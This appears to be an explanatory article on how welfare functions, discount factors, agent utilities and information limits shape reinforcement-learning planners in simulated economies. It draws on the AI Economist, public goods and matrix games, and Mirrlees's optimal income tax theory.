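# Social welfare objectives for machine-learned planners in simulated economies

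## What the agents want and what the planner wants

A simulated economy is a computer program that models a real one. It tracks who owns what, lets simulated people or firms act step by step, and calculates the consequences from fixed rules. Economists use such programs to try out taxes, transfers and other public policies that would be hard to test on a whole population. Since 2018, some researchers have put two kinds of learner into the same program. The agents are the simulated people or firms, and each learns to act in its own interest. The planner sets rules, taxes or transfers for all of them, and its training score is a measure of everyone's welfare. The choice of measure determines much of what the planner does.

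A useful example to have in mind is Gather-Trade-Build, the world that Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) built for *The AI Economist*. Four or ten agents move around a grid, pick up wood and stone, and trade them for coins. An agent can spend one unit of each material on a house, which pays it between 10 and 30 coins depending on its skill. A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At every step an agent picks one of 50 actions, such as moving left, bidding three coins for a piece of wood, or building. It makes the choice from its observations: the patch of grid around it, market prices, current tax rates, its own belongings and its own skill. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, here a neural network that gives each action a probability. (A tax policy is something else, namely a measure a government takes.)

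The agents learn their policies through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward it can expect in future. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) contrasts this with dynamic programming, the method economists traditionally use for decisions over time. Dynamic programming needs a complete model of how the economy moves from one state to the next, and it updates its solution across all states at each pass. Reinforcement learning needs only samples of what happened after particular actions, so it suits worlds that are easier to simulate than to solve. However, it offers weaker guarantees, and Rawat warns that the algorithms are sensitive to their settings and can stop at a poor policy without any sign of failure.

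### The two problems

Written side by side, the two learners' problems look almost alike:

Agent i: choose πᵢ to maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ uᵢₜ ], given the planner's rules and what the other agents do.

Planner: choose πₚ to maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ Wₜ ], given that the agents adapt to its rules.

Here π is a policy, E is an average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor below one, which makes later amounts count for less. Agent i's utility at step t is uᵢₜ, which typically rises with income and falls with work. Wₜ is the output of the welfare function, a formula that turns the situation of all the agents into one number. For both the agents and the planner, "want" refers to the quantity that training is meant to increase.

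An agent's objective doesn't include anyone else's utility. Other agents affect it only through the prices they cause or the resources they take. The planner's objective depends on everyone's situation, but the planner earns no income and builds no houses, so it can raise W only by changing what the agents find worth doing. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) describes one of the early learned planners, which hands out rewards and punishments to the players of a game. Its objective is the sum of what the players earn from the game itself, excluding the planner's own rewards and punishments, so it can raise that sum only by influencing what the players learn.

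### Four players and a shared fund

The two problems can have different solutions even when every agent is competent and nobody wishes anyone harm. Economists study this with the public goods game. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which four players decide how many of their coins to put into a common fund, which is multiplied by 1.6 and then returned to them. If each player starts with 10 coins and the fund is split equally, a player who contributes c coins ends the round with 10 − c + 0.4 × (the sum of all contributions).

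One contributed coin therefore becomes 1.6 coins for the group, of which its giver gets back 0.4. The giver is down 0.6, each of the other three is up 0.4, and the group as a whole is up 0.6. If players either keep everything or give everything, there are five possible cases:

| Players who give all 10 coins | Each giver ends with | Each keeper ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |
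| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |

A player who switches from keeping to giving loses 6 coins whatever the others do. Its total falls from 10 to 4 if nobody else gives, and from 22 to 16 if the other three do. An agent that maximises its own coins therefore keeps them, and when all four do the same, everyone ends with 10. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A planner that maximises the total number of coins selects the bottom row, where all four give and each ends with 16. An individual gets the most, 22 coins, by free riding while the other three give, which leaves each of them with 12.

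The conflict exists because the multiplier lies between 1 and 4. If it were below 1, contributing would reduce the total number of coins and would not serve the planner's objective either. Above 4, each contributed coin would return more than one coin to its giver, so self-interested players would contribute without a planner. Human players are also tempted to keep their coins, and in Koster and colleagues' experiment contributions under equal sharing fell from round to round.

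If selfish players repeat the game and know which round is the last, each does best to keep rather than give in that round. Giving in the round before then can't earn future goodwill, so they keep in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument fails when players don't know which round is the last, because it starts from that round. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep mechanism design* that social dilemmas of unknown length often have several equilibria, including some in which everyone cooperates and some in which everyone loses. A planner might then have the easier task of steering players towards a good equilibrium that already exists.

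### Better, and more equal

The move from the top row of the table to the bottom row is easy to judge because all four players gain. By the Pareto principle, a change that benefits someone and harms no one is an improvement. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no such change is possible.

If the fourth player joins in from the row with three givers, the total rises from 58 to 64, but the free rider drops from 22 to 16, so the Pareto principle does not rank either outcome above the other. A planner that ranks the bottom row higher must have an objective in which three gains of 4 coins outweigh one loss of 6. It would not need to make that trade-off if it could also move coins between players. All four could give, and the three original givers could then each pass 2 coins to the fourth, which leaves them with 14 each instead of 12 and the former free rider with the same 22. Whether an outcome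 is efficient therefore depends partly on what the planner can do.

Inequality is usually measured with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone holds the same amount and rises as holdings concentrate. It is computed by adding up the gaps between each person's holdings and every other person's (counting each pair twice), then dividing by 2 × the number of people × total holdings. For two people with 15 and 5 coins, the gaps sum to 20 and the divisor is 2 × 2 × 20 = 80, so the coefficient is 0.25. If one person has all 20 coins, it is 0.5, the highest value possible for two people; for N people, the maximum is (N − 1)/N. Koster and colleagues give a value of 0.38 for four players who hold 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, which they compare to wealth inequality in present-day Russia.

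The two ideas can conflict. If two people hold 10 coins each and one finds 5 more, the change is an improvement under the Pareto principle because nobody loses, but the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.1. If both people lose 5 coins instead, the coefficient stays at 0 although everyone is worse off. In the public goods game, the top and bottom rows both have a Gini coefficient of 0, so a planner that used only this measure would rank 10 coins each and 16 coins each as equally good.

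### A yardstick and an actor

Economists use the word "planner" in two senses. In the older sense, the planner is a thought experiment. *Welfare*, a chapter of the graduate textbook *Macroeconomics* (edited by Marina Azzimonti, Per Krusell, Alisdair McKay and Toshihiko Mukoyama, and scheduled for release by Oxford University Press in November 2026), describes a planner who decides what every person consumes at every date, limited only by the total quantity of goods. The planner maximises Σᵢ μᵢUᵢ, where Uᵢ is person i's discounted utility and μᵢ is a welfare weight, the importance the planner attaches to that utility. Nobody responds to this planner, because it leaves them nothing to decide. Economists use it to work out the best conceivable allocation, as a benchmark for actual ones.

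Suppose the planner divides 20 coins between two people whose utility is the logarithm of their coins. The division that maximizes the weighted sum of their utilities is proportional to the weights, so equal weights give each person 10 coins, and weights of 3 to 1 give them 15 and 5. Both divisions are Pareto efficient, and varying the weights produces every other efficient division.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies a similar planner, a single AI agent that acts for several people who discount the future at different rates. Its objective is the unweighted sum of their discounted payoffs. The same theory covers unequal weights, since one can multiply each person's payoffs by their weight before summing.

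The planner in a simulation like Gather-Trade-Build is an actor with limited means. It sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of every tax year, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. It cannot see agents' skill levels or order them to build houses. In the public goods game, the benchmark planner sets each agent's contribution to 10 coins, but a planner with limited means has to make giving worthwhile, for instance with a subsidy of more than 0.6 coins for each coin contributed or a fine of 7 coins for keeping everything. With that fine, a lone free rider ends with 15 coins, one fewer than it would have by giving, and if all four agents give, the planner collects no fines.

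Baumann and colleagues point out that a planner with unlimited money could make any such game fully cooperative by paying each player whatever the others earn, since each player would then gain most by maximizing the group's total. With the four players here, that rule would pay each one 48 extra coins, or 192 coins from outside to secure a gain of 24. Their own planner has a cap on payments and a charge for using them. It began by rewarding cooperation. Once the players mostly cooperated, it switched to punishing defection, which was now cheaper because there was so little defection left to punish.

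### What markets manage without a planner

The benchmark planner is not needed for efficiency in a competitive equilibrium, where everyone takes prices as given and supply meets demand in every market. The first welfare theorem holds that such an equilibrium is Pareto efficient, assuming that each consumer could always be made slightly happier by slightly more of something.

The proof in the textbook chapter starts with another allocation that suits everyone at least as well and one person better. At the market's prices, that person's new bundle must cost more than their income, or they would have bought it already. Nobody else's new bundle can cost less than their old one, because they could then have spent the difference on something they liked more. So the new allocation costs more than everybody's combined income. But firms already earn the highest profit they can at these prices, so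 no production plan open to them yields goods worth that much, and the new allocation cannot be produced.

Blaug's *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated* lists externalities, public goods, economies of scale and imperfect information among the exceptions. An externality is an effect on others that the price of an activity doesn't include. In the public goods game, every contribution creates one, because each coin contributed brings the other players 1.2 coins that they don't pay for. The textbook chapter works through a harmful externality, in which each firm's production lowers the productivity of all the others. Firms ignore this damage, and in this deliberately stark example people work the same number of hours however severe it is.

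The theorem also fails when firms have market power, because a firm that can set its own price gains by producing less. In the chapter's model, the firm charges ε/(ε − 1) times its cost, where ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one per cent. With ε = 5, the price is 25 per cent above cost, workers earn 80 per cent of what they produce, and output and hours are lower than the benchmark planner would choose.

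Even where the theorem holds, it does not determine who gets what. Every division of the 20 coins is efficient, including one that leaves a person with none. Which efficient outcome the market reaches depends on what people owned to begin with. The textbook chapter shows that a competitive outcome is always the one that would be picked by some benchmark planner who gives more weight to people with more initial wealth. The chapter treats this as a mathematical device and states that it does not make the outcome just.

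The second welfare theorem offers a way to separate efficiency from distribution. Under certain conditions on preferences and technology, a competitive market can reach any efficient allocation if the government first redistributes wealth through lump-sum transfers. The size of a lump-sum transfer does not depend on anything the recipient does. An income tax is not lump-sum, because it depends on how much a person earns. At tax rate t, a worker who produces w in an hour keeps only (1 − t)w, so some hours that would have been worth working no longer are. A lump-sum tax on skill would avoid this problem, but the government would have to know everyone's skill, which a planner that observes only earnings does not know.

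In the public goods game, the rule for dividing the fund also affects the players' incentives to contribute. If four players start with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and contribute everything, the fund pays out 25.6 coins under either of two rules. If it pays in proportion to contributions, the players end with 16, 3.2, 3.2 and 3.2, as unequal as they began, and each has good reason to give. If it pays equal shares, everyone gets 6.4 and the Gini coefficient is zero, but the richest player could have had 12.4 by keeping its coins.

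A planner may correct an inefficiency or redistribute income. In Baumann and colleagues' games it corrects an inefficiency, and anyone who accepts the Pareto principle can agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. Of the tax systems that Zheng and colleagues compared in Gather-Trade-Build, the untaxed market had the highest productivity and the lowest equality. The argument for taxing there is therefore mostly about distribution, and it can be no stronger than the case for the planner's welfare function.

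### From the thought experiment to the learned planner

Vilfredo Pareto stated the first welfare theorem in 1906, and Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu gave it its modern form in the early 1950s. In that tradition, the planner knows everyone's preferences. Mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired outcome, drops this assumption. Tacchetti and colleagues illustrate mechanism design with a sealed-bid auction. Buyers understate what the item is worth to them if the highest bidder pays its own bid, but honesty is their best strategy if the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, as in the auction William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Such results are exact but hard to extend, and even the sale of two items to two bidders is only partly solved.

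In agent-based models, researchers wrote simple behavioural rules for many agents and simulated the results instead of solving equations. But the agents did not adapt cleverly to a new tax, and researchers usually had to choose the form of the planner's rule by hand.

Learned planners replaced handwritten rules with a trained policy. In 2018 Baumann and colleagues ran experiments with two players, each with a single adjustable number that set how likely it was to cooperate. In the first AI Economist paper, from 2020, both the taxpayers and the tax-setter learned. A sequel, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), presented the work as a proof of concept and explicitly declined to endorse its learned policies for actual policymaking. In 2022 Koster and colleagues trained a planner to win votes instead of maximising a welfare formula.

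Much of the work since then has gone into larger simulations and new settings. Rawat's survey covers TaxAI (2024), a tax simulation calibrated to United States data that can hold ten thousand households, and a 2025 method that trains a government against 1,000 learning followers in TaxAI, where earlier multi-agent runs had used a hundred. It also covers RICE-N, a climate model in which the learners are regions that bargain over emission cuts. RICE-N has no central planner, so the researchers vary the negotiation rules themselves and compare what the regions learn to do under each set of rules.

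## Specifying the agents' utility and the weight of time

The agents respond to taxes according to a utility function written by researchers, and the planner's welfare score often uses the same function. When it does, a mistake in the function can distort both the agents' response to a tax and the planner's measure of how much good the tax has done.

### What an extra coin is worth

Zheng and colleagues train every agent in Gather-Trade-Build on the same formula:

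u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L, with η = 0.23

C is the number of coins the agent holds after tax, and L is all the labour it has done since the run began. Economists call the first term isoelastic utility. It rises more slowly as C grows, and η controls how quickly it flattens. With η = 0 every coin would be worth the same, and as η approaches 1 the term becomes the logarithm of C. In between, one more coin is worth roughly C^(−η). An agent with 10 coins gains 0.58 from an eleventh, while an agent with 1,000 coins gains 0.20 from one more. The extra coin is worth about a third as much to the richer agent, whereas under logarithmic utility it would be worth about a hundredth as much.

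The second term measures effort. Moving or gathering takes 0.21 units, trading 0.05 and building a house 2.1, and the hundredth house takes as much effort as the first. Since each extra coin adds less utility while the effort per house stays the same, an agent eventually gains nothing by working more. The least skilled builder earns 10 coins per house. If it already has the materials and no better use for them, building is worth the effort until it owns about 880 coins. A tax that takes half of each payment lowers that stopping point to about 40 coins (ignoring the agent's share of the refunded revenue and the delay before the tax is due). The drop is about twentyfold because the utility of an extra coin declines slowly as wealth grows.

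The parameter η affects how hard agents work under a tax. It also affects how much the objective of a planner that adds up utilities rises when a coin moves from a rich agent to a poor one. A researcher who raised η to give the poor more weight in that objective would therefore change the agents' behaviour as well.

In a simpler test economy, where 100 agents each choose their hours once, Zheng and colleagues use income − 0.0005 × hours^3.5 instead. An extra coin is worth the same to every agent, and long hours become steeply more unpleasant. An agent with a wage of 10 coins an hour does best to work about 32 hours untaxed and 24 hours at a tax rate of 50 per cent. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of income, the percentage change in income when the share people keep of an extra coin changes by one per cent. Here it is 1/(3.5 − 1) = 0.4 for every agent, so the choice of exponent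 also sets how strongly agents respond to taxes. In Gather-Trade-Build, the elasticity can't be calculated from the utility formula alone, because it also depends on prices and on what the other agents do.

### Rewarding the change in utility

An agent's coin C and labor L are both running totals. If its reward at each step were its current utility, a coin earned at step 10 would raise the reward at that step and every later one, while a coin earned at the last step would raise it only once. Zheng and colleagues instead set the reward to the change in utility, rₜ = uₜ − uₜ₋₁. An agent gets a small negative reward when it walks and a positive one when the income from building a house adds more utility than the effort takes away.

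Over a run of H steps, the agent maximises the expected value of u₀ plus the discounted rewards. In that sum, the utility at any step between the first and the last appears twice: with weight γᵗ in its own reward and with weight −γᵗ⁺¹ in the next one. Collecting the terms gives

u₀ + Σₜ₌₁ᴴ γᵗ(uₜ − uₜ₋₁) = (1 − γ) Σₜ₌₀ᴴ⁻¹ γᵗuₜ + γᴴu_H

As a check, let utility go from 0 to 4 to 10 over two steps, with γ = 0.9. The rewards are 4 and 6, so the left side is 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 6 = 8.46. The right side is 0.1 × 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 10, which is also 8.46.

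The weights on the right add up to one, so the agent maximises a weighted average of its utility levels over the run. With γ = 1, only the final level would matter. Zheng and colleagues use γ = 0.998 and H = 1,000, which puts 13.5 per cent of the weight on the final state and 86.5 per cent on the path leading to it. Earlier parts of the path get more weight, with 18 per cent of the total on the first tax year and 3 per cent on the last, excluding the final state. Rawat restates the agents' goal as a discounted sum of utility levels, which is close to the path term but would give the final state only about 0.03 per cent of the weight.

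The planner's reward has the same form, the change in social welfare from one step to the next, with the same γ. Its objective therefore depends on when welfare rises as well as by how much. Suppose one tax schedule raises welfare from 0 to 80 at step 100 and holds it there, while another leaves it at 0 until step 500 and then raises it to 100. The second economy ends up better off, but the planner's discounted return is 80 × 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 65 under the first schedule and 100 × 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 37 under the second, so the objective favors the first.

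Zheng and colleagues list the discount factor, 0.998, with training settings such as the learning rates rather than with η and the labour costs. This is normal in reinforcement learning, where the discount factor also affects how well training works, but for a planner it determines how much later welfare counts. Rawat mentions a 2023 study by Atashbar and Shi that reported instability at high discount factors, and found no macroeconomic study that had tested a realistic range of values.

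### Whose discount rate?

The obvious discount factor for the planner is the agents' own. If welfare is a sum of utilities with fixed weights, the planner's objective is then the weighted sum of the agents' objectives. With any other factor, the planner may overrule a trade-off that an agent would have made for itself.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, objected to any discounting of utility. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he called it "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones, and blamed the habit on a weak imagination. His objection doesn't apply to money, because anyone who can lend at interest will value a pound today above a pound next year, whatever they think about their future enjoyment. Extra money can also add less utility over time because people get richer. An agent in Gather-Trade-Build that goes from 10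 coins to 1,000 gets about a third as much utility from a late coin as from an early one, even with γ = 1.

Giving future utility the same weight as present utility can require large sacrifices today. In Ramsey's example, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300, which Ramsey admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. The sum of utilities over an endless future can also be infinite, so Ramsey instead minimised the total shortfall from the best attainable level of enjoyment.

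A simulation that stops after a fixed number of steps doesn't have the second problem. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulate up to 100 workers played by a language model, usually for 3,000 steps, and both the workers and the planner maximise undiscounted sums. A worker's utility at each step depends on that step's income and hours, so every step counts equally. By contrast, setting γ = 1 in Gather-Trade-Build would make coins and effort count equally whenever they came, so an agent that was poor until the last step would score the same as one that had been rich throughout, if both finished with the same coins and total labour.

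Ramsey gave a reason for planners that discount to do so at a constant rate. If people in 1928 discounted heavily for the first fifty years and lightly after that, they would weigh the year 2050 against 2000 at the low rate, but people alive in 2000 would use the high rate and might reverse the decision. Discounting by powers of a single γ avoids this reversal. In Ramsey's example of a constant rate, the value of enjoyment halves every hundred years. At 0.998 per step, it halves in about three and a half tax years.

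### The case for a more patient planner

Between full discounting and none, some economists argue that the planner should discount, but less than its citizens do. One reason is that the future will contain other people. Farhi and Werning (2006), in *Inequality, Social Discounting and Progressive Estate Taxation*, start from a parent who cares about a child. The parent's utility is u(c₀) + βu(c₁), where c₀ is the parent's consumption, c₁ is the child's and β is below one. A planner that values only the parent uses the same β. But if it also gives the child's own utility a weight of α, it maximises

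u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + αu(c₁) = u(c₀) + (β + α)u(c₁)

With β = 0.8 and α = 0.1, the planner's discount factor is 0.9. The child now counts twice, once through the parent's affection and once directly.

Even a small α can have a large effect on inequality. In the full model, people's needs vary at random and only they know how urgent those needs are, so a planner that insures them must use rewards and penalties to keep their claims honest. If welfare counts only the first generation, the efficient plan passes these rewards and penalties on to all descendants in full. Inequality then grows without limit and almost everyone's consumption falls towards zero. *Inequality and Social Discounting* (Farhi and Werning, 2007), the published version, shows that this doesn't happen if later generations have any direct weight.

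Caplin and Leahy (2023), in *Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate*, accept that a planner may care more about future generations than today's citizens do, but argue that a lower discount rate is usually a poor way to act on that concern. Suppose savings earn 5 per cent, and a project would take 100 coins from people now and give 102 to the young next year. If the government instead leaves people their 100 coins, they will have 105 next year. It can then tax them 102 for the young, who get as much as they would have from the project, while the owners keep 3. This argument requires lump-sum transfers and a market where people can save at interest. Gather-Trade-Build has neither, since the planner can only set an income tax and agents can't borrow or lend.

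Under standard assumptions, a planner that cares more about the future also cares less about the elderly, as Eden (2023) shows in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*. In a simple version, the planner accepts each person's own yearly discount factor β within their life and multiplies the weight of each successive birth year by δ. Someone aged a at date t was born at t − a, so a gain to them has weight δᵗ⁻ᵃβᵃ = δᵗ(β/δ)ᵃ. This weight falls with age whenever δ is larger than β. If β = 0.95 and δ = 0.96, a person forty years older than another gets 66 per cent of the weight for the same gain in utility.

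Caplin and Leahy think a different argument for patience, concerning a single person over time, survives their criticism. They first made it in *The social discount rate* (2004). People may discount the past as well as the future, and later regret how much they spent when they were young. If the young self values two periods as u₁ + 0.8u₂ and the old self values them as 0.8u₁ + u₂, a planner that gives the old self half as much weight as the young one maximises 1.4u₁ + 1.3u₂. Its discount factor is therefore about 0.93, compared with the young self's 0.8. Transfers cannot replace this weighting, because a government can move money between two people who are alive at the same time but not between a person's younger and older selves.

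Caplin and Leahy acknowledge, however, that the young self loses, and here the charge of paternalism is strongest. If someone prefers 10 units of utility now to 12 next year, and nobody else is affected, a planner that makes them wait replaces their judgement with its own. Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz, whom Caplin and Leahy quote, saw no good reason to accept people's choices between goods but not their choices between dates. A defender of the patient planner has to reply that the older self is entitled to a say and had none when the choice was made. That reply seems more plausible for decisions a person can't undo, such as how much to save for old age.

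In Gather-Trade-Build the same agents are present from the first step to the last, so concern for future generations gives no reason to make the planner more patient than they are. Only Ramsey's objection and the argument from older selves could justify a more patient planner. The charge of paternalism against such a planner is also weak, because the agents' discount factor of 0.998, which it would override, is a training setting that nobody measured in real people.

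### Learners, imitators and personas

So far the agents have been learners that maximise a utility function. This is the natural choice for a designer who trusts the function more than the available data. The data show how people behaved under past policies, but people may behave differently once a policy changes, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. A learner can work out a response to a tax that no one has ever tried. Zheng and colleagues defend the assumption of rational agents by arguing that taxes are high-stakes and recur, so people have the motive and opportunity to learn. Their agents differ in skill and starting place, but not in how much they like money or dislike work.

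Real people use rules of thumb, and they often mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. A partly trained learner may resemble them more closely than a fully trained one. Rawat describes a 2025 model by Kaplowitz in which households learn the value of saving from experience. In the model, unemployed households that used to have few assets spend more of a windfall than those that used to have many. The gap is about 20 cents of each extra dollar, close to the one in real data (roughly 50 cents against 34). A planner's designer who used this idea would have to decide how much to train the simulated citizens, since more training would change their behavior.

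Researchers can instead record people playing a game and train a network to imitate them by predicting each player's next move. Koster and colleagues did this for the public goods game, and trained their planner on the imitators before trying it on new people. The method needs no theory of what players want, but it assumes that they will react to a new rule much as they reacted to the rules in the recordings. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that the planner's purpose is to find a rule that isn't in the recordings. One remedy is to train a planner on imitators, record new people playing under it, and repeat the training with the new data. Imitators can also miss sudden shifts in group behaviour, such as the jump in telephone ownership once enough people had telephones. Players who know that the recordings will shape the planner's rule may play to influence it.

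An imitator predicts moves without having a utility, so the planner needs some other measure of welfare, such as coins or votes. Researchers can instead try to infer a utility function from the recordings and assume that players will keep pursuing it. But many functions may fit the same behaviour, and Tacchetti and colleagues add that people rarely make the unusual moves that would distinguish these functions.

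The third approach has a language model play a character. Karten and colleagues draw their workers' skills from a distribution fitted to United States census data, and add an age, an occupation, a gender and a short biography. One worker is a 32-year-old start-up founder who feels that high taxes punish success. This approach assumes that the model learned enough about such people from its training text to choose working hours as they would. Karten and colleagues caution that they sampled the personal traits separately, so the simulated population only roughly reproduces how traits are correlated in real people, and that a single model with 8 billion parameters plays every part.

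These workers also choose less freely than their biographies suggest. Each still has an isoelastic utility with a labour cost, and its prompt can include a message that its last change in hours lowered its utility and that it should now change hours in the opposite direction. The biography matters most in a version that adds a penalty for dissatisfaction. At each step the model judges whether the worker is satisfied with the tax policy. If not, utility falls by a fixed amount, large enough that a mismatch of one tax bracket halves utility. In one example, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 keeps 68 per cent of the next dollar, against a target of 65 per cent, and reports being satisfied. Teachers stay satisfied over a wide range of hours, while entrepreneurs become dissatisfied above 50 hours a week.

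### If measured utility is not what people care about

Comparing agents' behaviour with data can reveal some errors in their utility function but not others. If real people dislike work more than the function assumes, they will work less than the agents do. But suppose everyone also dislikes living in an unequal society. In a large population, no single person's choices noticeably affect inequality, so people work, trade and save as if they didn't mind it, and agents without this dislike would behave the same way.

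The planner can still choose the wrong tax. Suppose average measured utility is 10 under one tax, with a Gini coefficient of 0.5, and 9.5 under another, with a coefficient of 0.2. The planner picks the first. But if each person's true utility is lower than measured by twice the Gini coefficient, the true averages are 9.0 and 9.1, and the second tax is better. The same can happen with clean air, safe streets or anything else that matters to people but that they can't change individually. More data on their working hours wouldn't expose the mistake, and more training would only help the planner maximise the wrong quantity.

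The satisfaction penalty is meant to bring some of this into the formula, but it makes the planner's target depend on a language model's judgments. Karten and colleagues follow one worker whose utility starts about 30,000 units below its isoelastic part because of the penalty. Nearly all of that gap closes as the planner revises the taxes. This raises the planner's score, but whether it would be a real gain for a person depends on how well the model's judgment matches what such a person would feel, which the experiments don't test. Researchers could ask people directly, though Tacchetti and colleagues warn that what people say they prefer may not match what they choose.

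## Deciding what the planner may do and what it may see

A planner's score depends on its powers as well as on the agents' utility. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) identifies the planner's means and its insight into the players as two limits on how far it can raise welfare. These limits are linked, because a planner that knows what each agent is able to do can give orders, while one that sees only what agents choose to do has to give them an incentive to make the right choice.

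### What changes when skill is hidden

Suppose two people each have eight hours a day. One produces 4 coins an hour and the other 2. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their coins plus the logarithm of their free hours, and the planner maximises the sum of the two utilities.

If the planner can observe skill and command labour, the problem is easy. The skilled person works five hours and produces 20 coins, the other works two hours and produces 4, and each receives 12. With logarithmic utility and equal weights, equal shares are again best, and most of the work goes to the person whose hours yield more. Mirrlees (1971), in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, calls such a plan the full optimum and notes the curious result that, with this utility function, more skilled people end up worse off. Here the skilled person has as many coins as the other but half the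 free time.

Now suppose the planner sees only income. It offers 12 coins to anyone who earns either 20 or 4. The skilled person can earn 4 coins in a single hour, collect 12 and keep seven hours free. Each person then produces 4 coins, so the planner has promised 24 coins when only 8 exist.

A workable plan must therefore meet an incentive constraint: nobody may prefer an option meant for someone else that they could take undetected. With this utility function, a person prefers the option with the larger product of coins and free hours. For the skilled person, that product is 12 × 3 = 36 for the intended option and 12 × 7 = 84 for the other one. If the required incomes stay at 20 and 4, the planner must give the skilled person at least 16.8 coins, which leaves 7.2 for the other person (16.8 × 3 and 7.2 × 7 are both 50.4). The best plan would adjust the incomes too, but the skilled person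 would still be better off, because under any income tax an abler person can earn a less able person's income in less time.

*On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* calls the problem first-best without this constraint and second-best with it. In one case that Mirrlees calculated, with a realistic spread of skills, the first-best solution gives everyone 0.19 units of consumption, where an average worker produces 0.40 in a full day. Under the best income tax, the second-best solution, a person at the tenth percentile of skill consumes 0.10 and one at the ninety-ninth consumes 0.38. The tax on an extra unit of income is 16 to 26 per cent. Mirrlees had expected the analysis to support high rates and admitted that it did not. Rates stayed below 40 per cent under a more egalitarian objective, but were between 49 and 60 per cent when the spread of skills was also much wider.

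In theory, the planner can still reach the full optimum by taxing people on their hours as well as their income, because it can then divide income by hours to work out their skill. Mirrlees did not think such a tax fully practicable, and a skilled person could pass as unskilled by overstating their hours.

Designers often add two further restrictions. Anonymity requires the mechanism to treat people alike if they do the same things. Budget balance requires the planner to pay out exactly what it collects. A designer can drop either restriction, but not the incentive constraint, which hidden information imposes on the planner.

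### Rewards and punishments

Baumann and colleagues gave their planner the most direct instrument. After each round of a two-player game, it could raise or lower each player's payoff by up to 3 points. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point whatever the other does, but raises the total by 2.

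Ordinary reinforcement learning works badly for this planner. Its payments come too late to change the moves they respond to, and since they don't count towards its objective, they matter only through what the players learn from them. Baumann and colleagues therefore made the planner look ahead to each player's next learning step. They assumed that a player shifts its probability of cooperating in whichever direction raises its own payoff, payments included. The planner works out how a small change in its payments would alter that shift, and how the shift would alter the total payoff:

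change in the planner's payments ∝ Σᵢ (effect of the payments on player i's next step) × (effect of that step on the total payoff)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a bonus of less than 1 point for cooperating only slows the players' drift towards defection, while a larger bonus reverses it.

The experiments covered two other games as well. In Chicken, a lone defector gets 3.5 points and a lone cooperator 2, so a player does best to cooperate if the other defects. In Stag Hunt, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator 0, so the only reason to defect is fear that the other will. The players began with a 25 per cent chance of cooperating and played 4,000 rounds. The planner was then switched off for another 4,000. These are averages over ten runs:

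| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate, no planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Both cooperate, with planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Both cooperate, after switch-off | 0.5% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Total payoff, no planner | 2.02 | 5.44 | 2.00 |
| Total payoff, with planner | 5.98 | 6.00 | 5.96 |
| Total payoff, after switch-off | 2.60 | 5.73 | 5.99 |

Cooperation survived in Stag Hunt because mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium there, so the planner only had to bring the players to it. It collapsed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Results in Chicken were in between and varied widely from run to run, but a planner could add less there because the players already earned 5.44 of a possible 6 points without one, since one of them usually gave way.

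The planner's payments in the Prisoner's Dilemma averaged 0.77 points per round and fell towards zero once it relied on punishing defection. The planner still can't be removed, because the players cooperate only under the threat of punishment.

Baumann and colleagues also tested a budget-balanced planner, which could only move points from one player to the other. Mutual cooperation fell to 91 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 69 per cent in Stag Hunt, and barely changed in Chicken. They suggest that the most effective intervention in Stag Hunt is to make mutual defection less attractive, which transfers between the players can't do for both at once. But cooperating becomes the better choice in all three games if a lone defector has to hand more than 1 point to the cooperator. The Stag Hunt results had a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, about what seven successful runs and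 three complete failures would produce. So the planner probably had enough power but sometimes failed to learn how to use it.

The planner's access to information mattered more than budget balance in two of the three games. In the main experiments, the planner could see the players' internal parameters and calculate exactly how their behaviour affected payoffs. When it had to estimate these effects from sampled play, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61 per cent and average payments rose more than fourfold, to 3.31 points. Baumann and colleagues warn that players may have reason to hide their parameters. A planner could instead infer them from the players' moves, but the experiments didn't test this.

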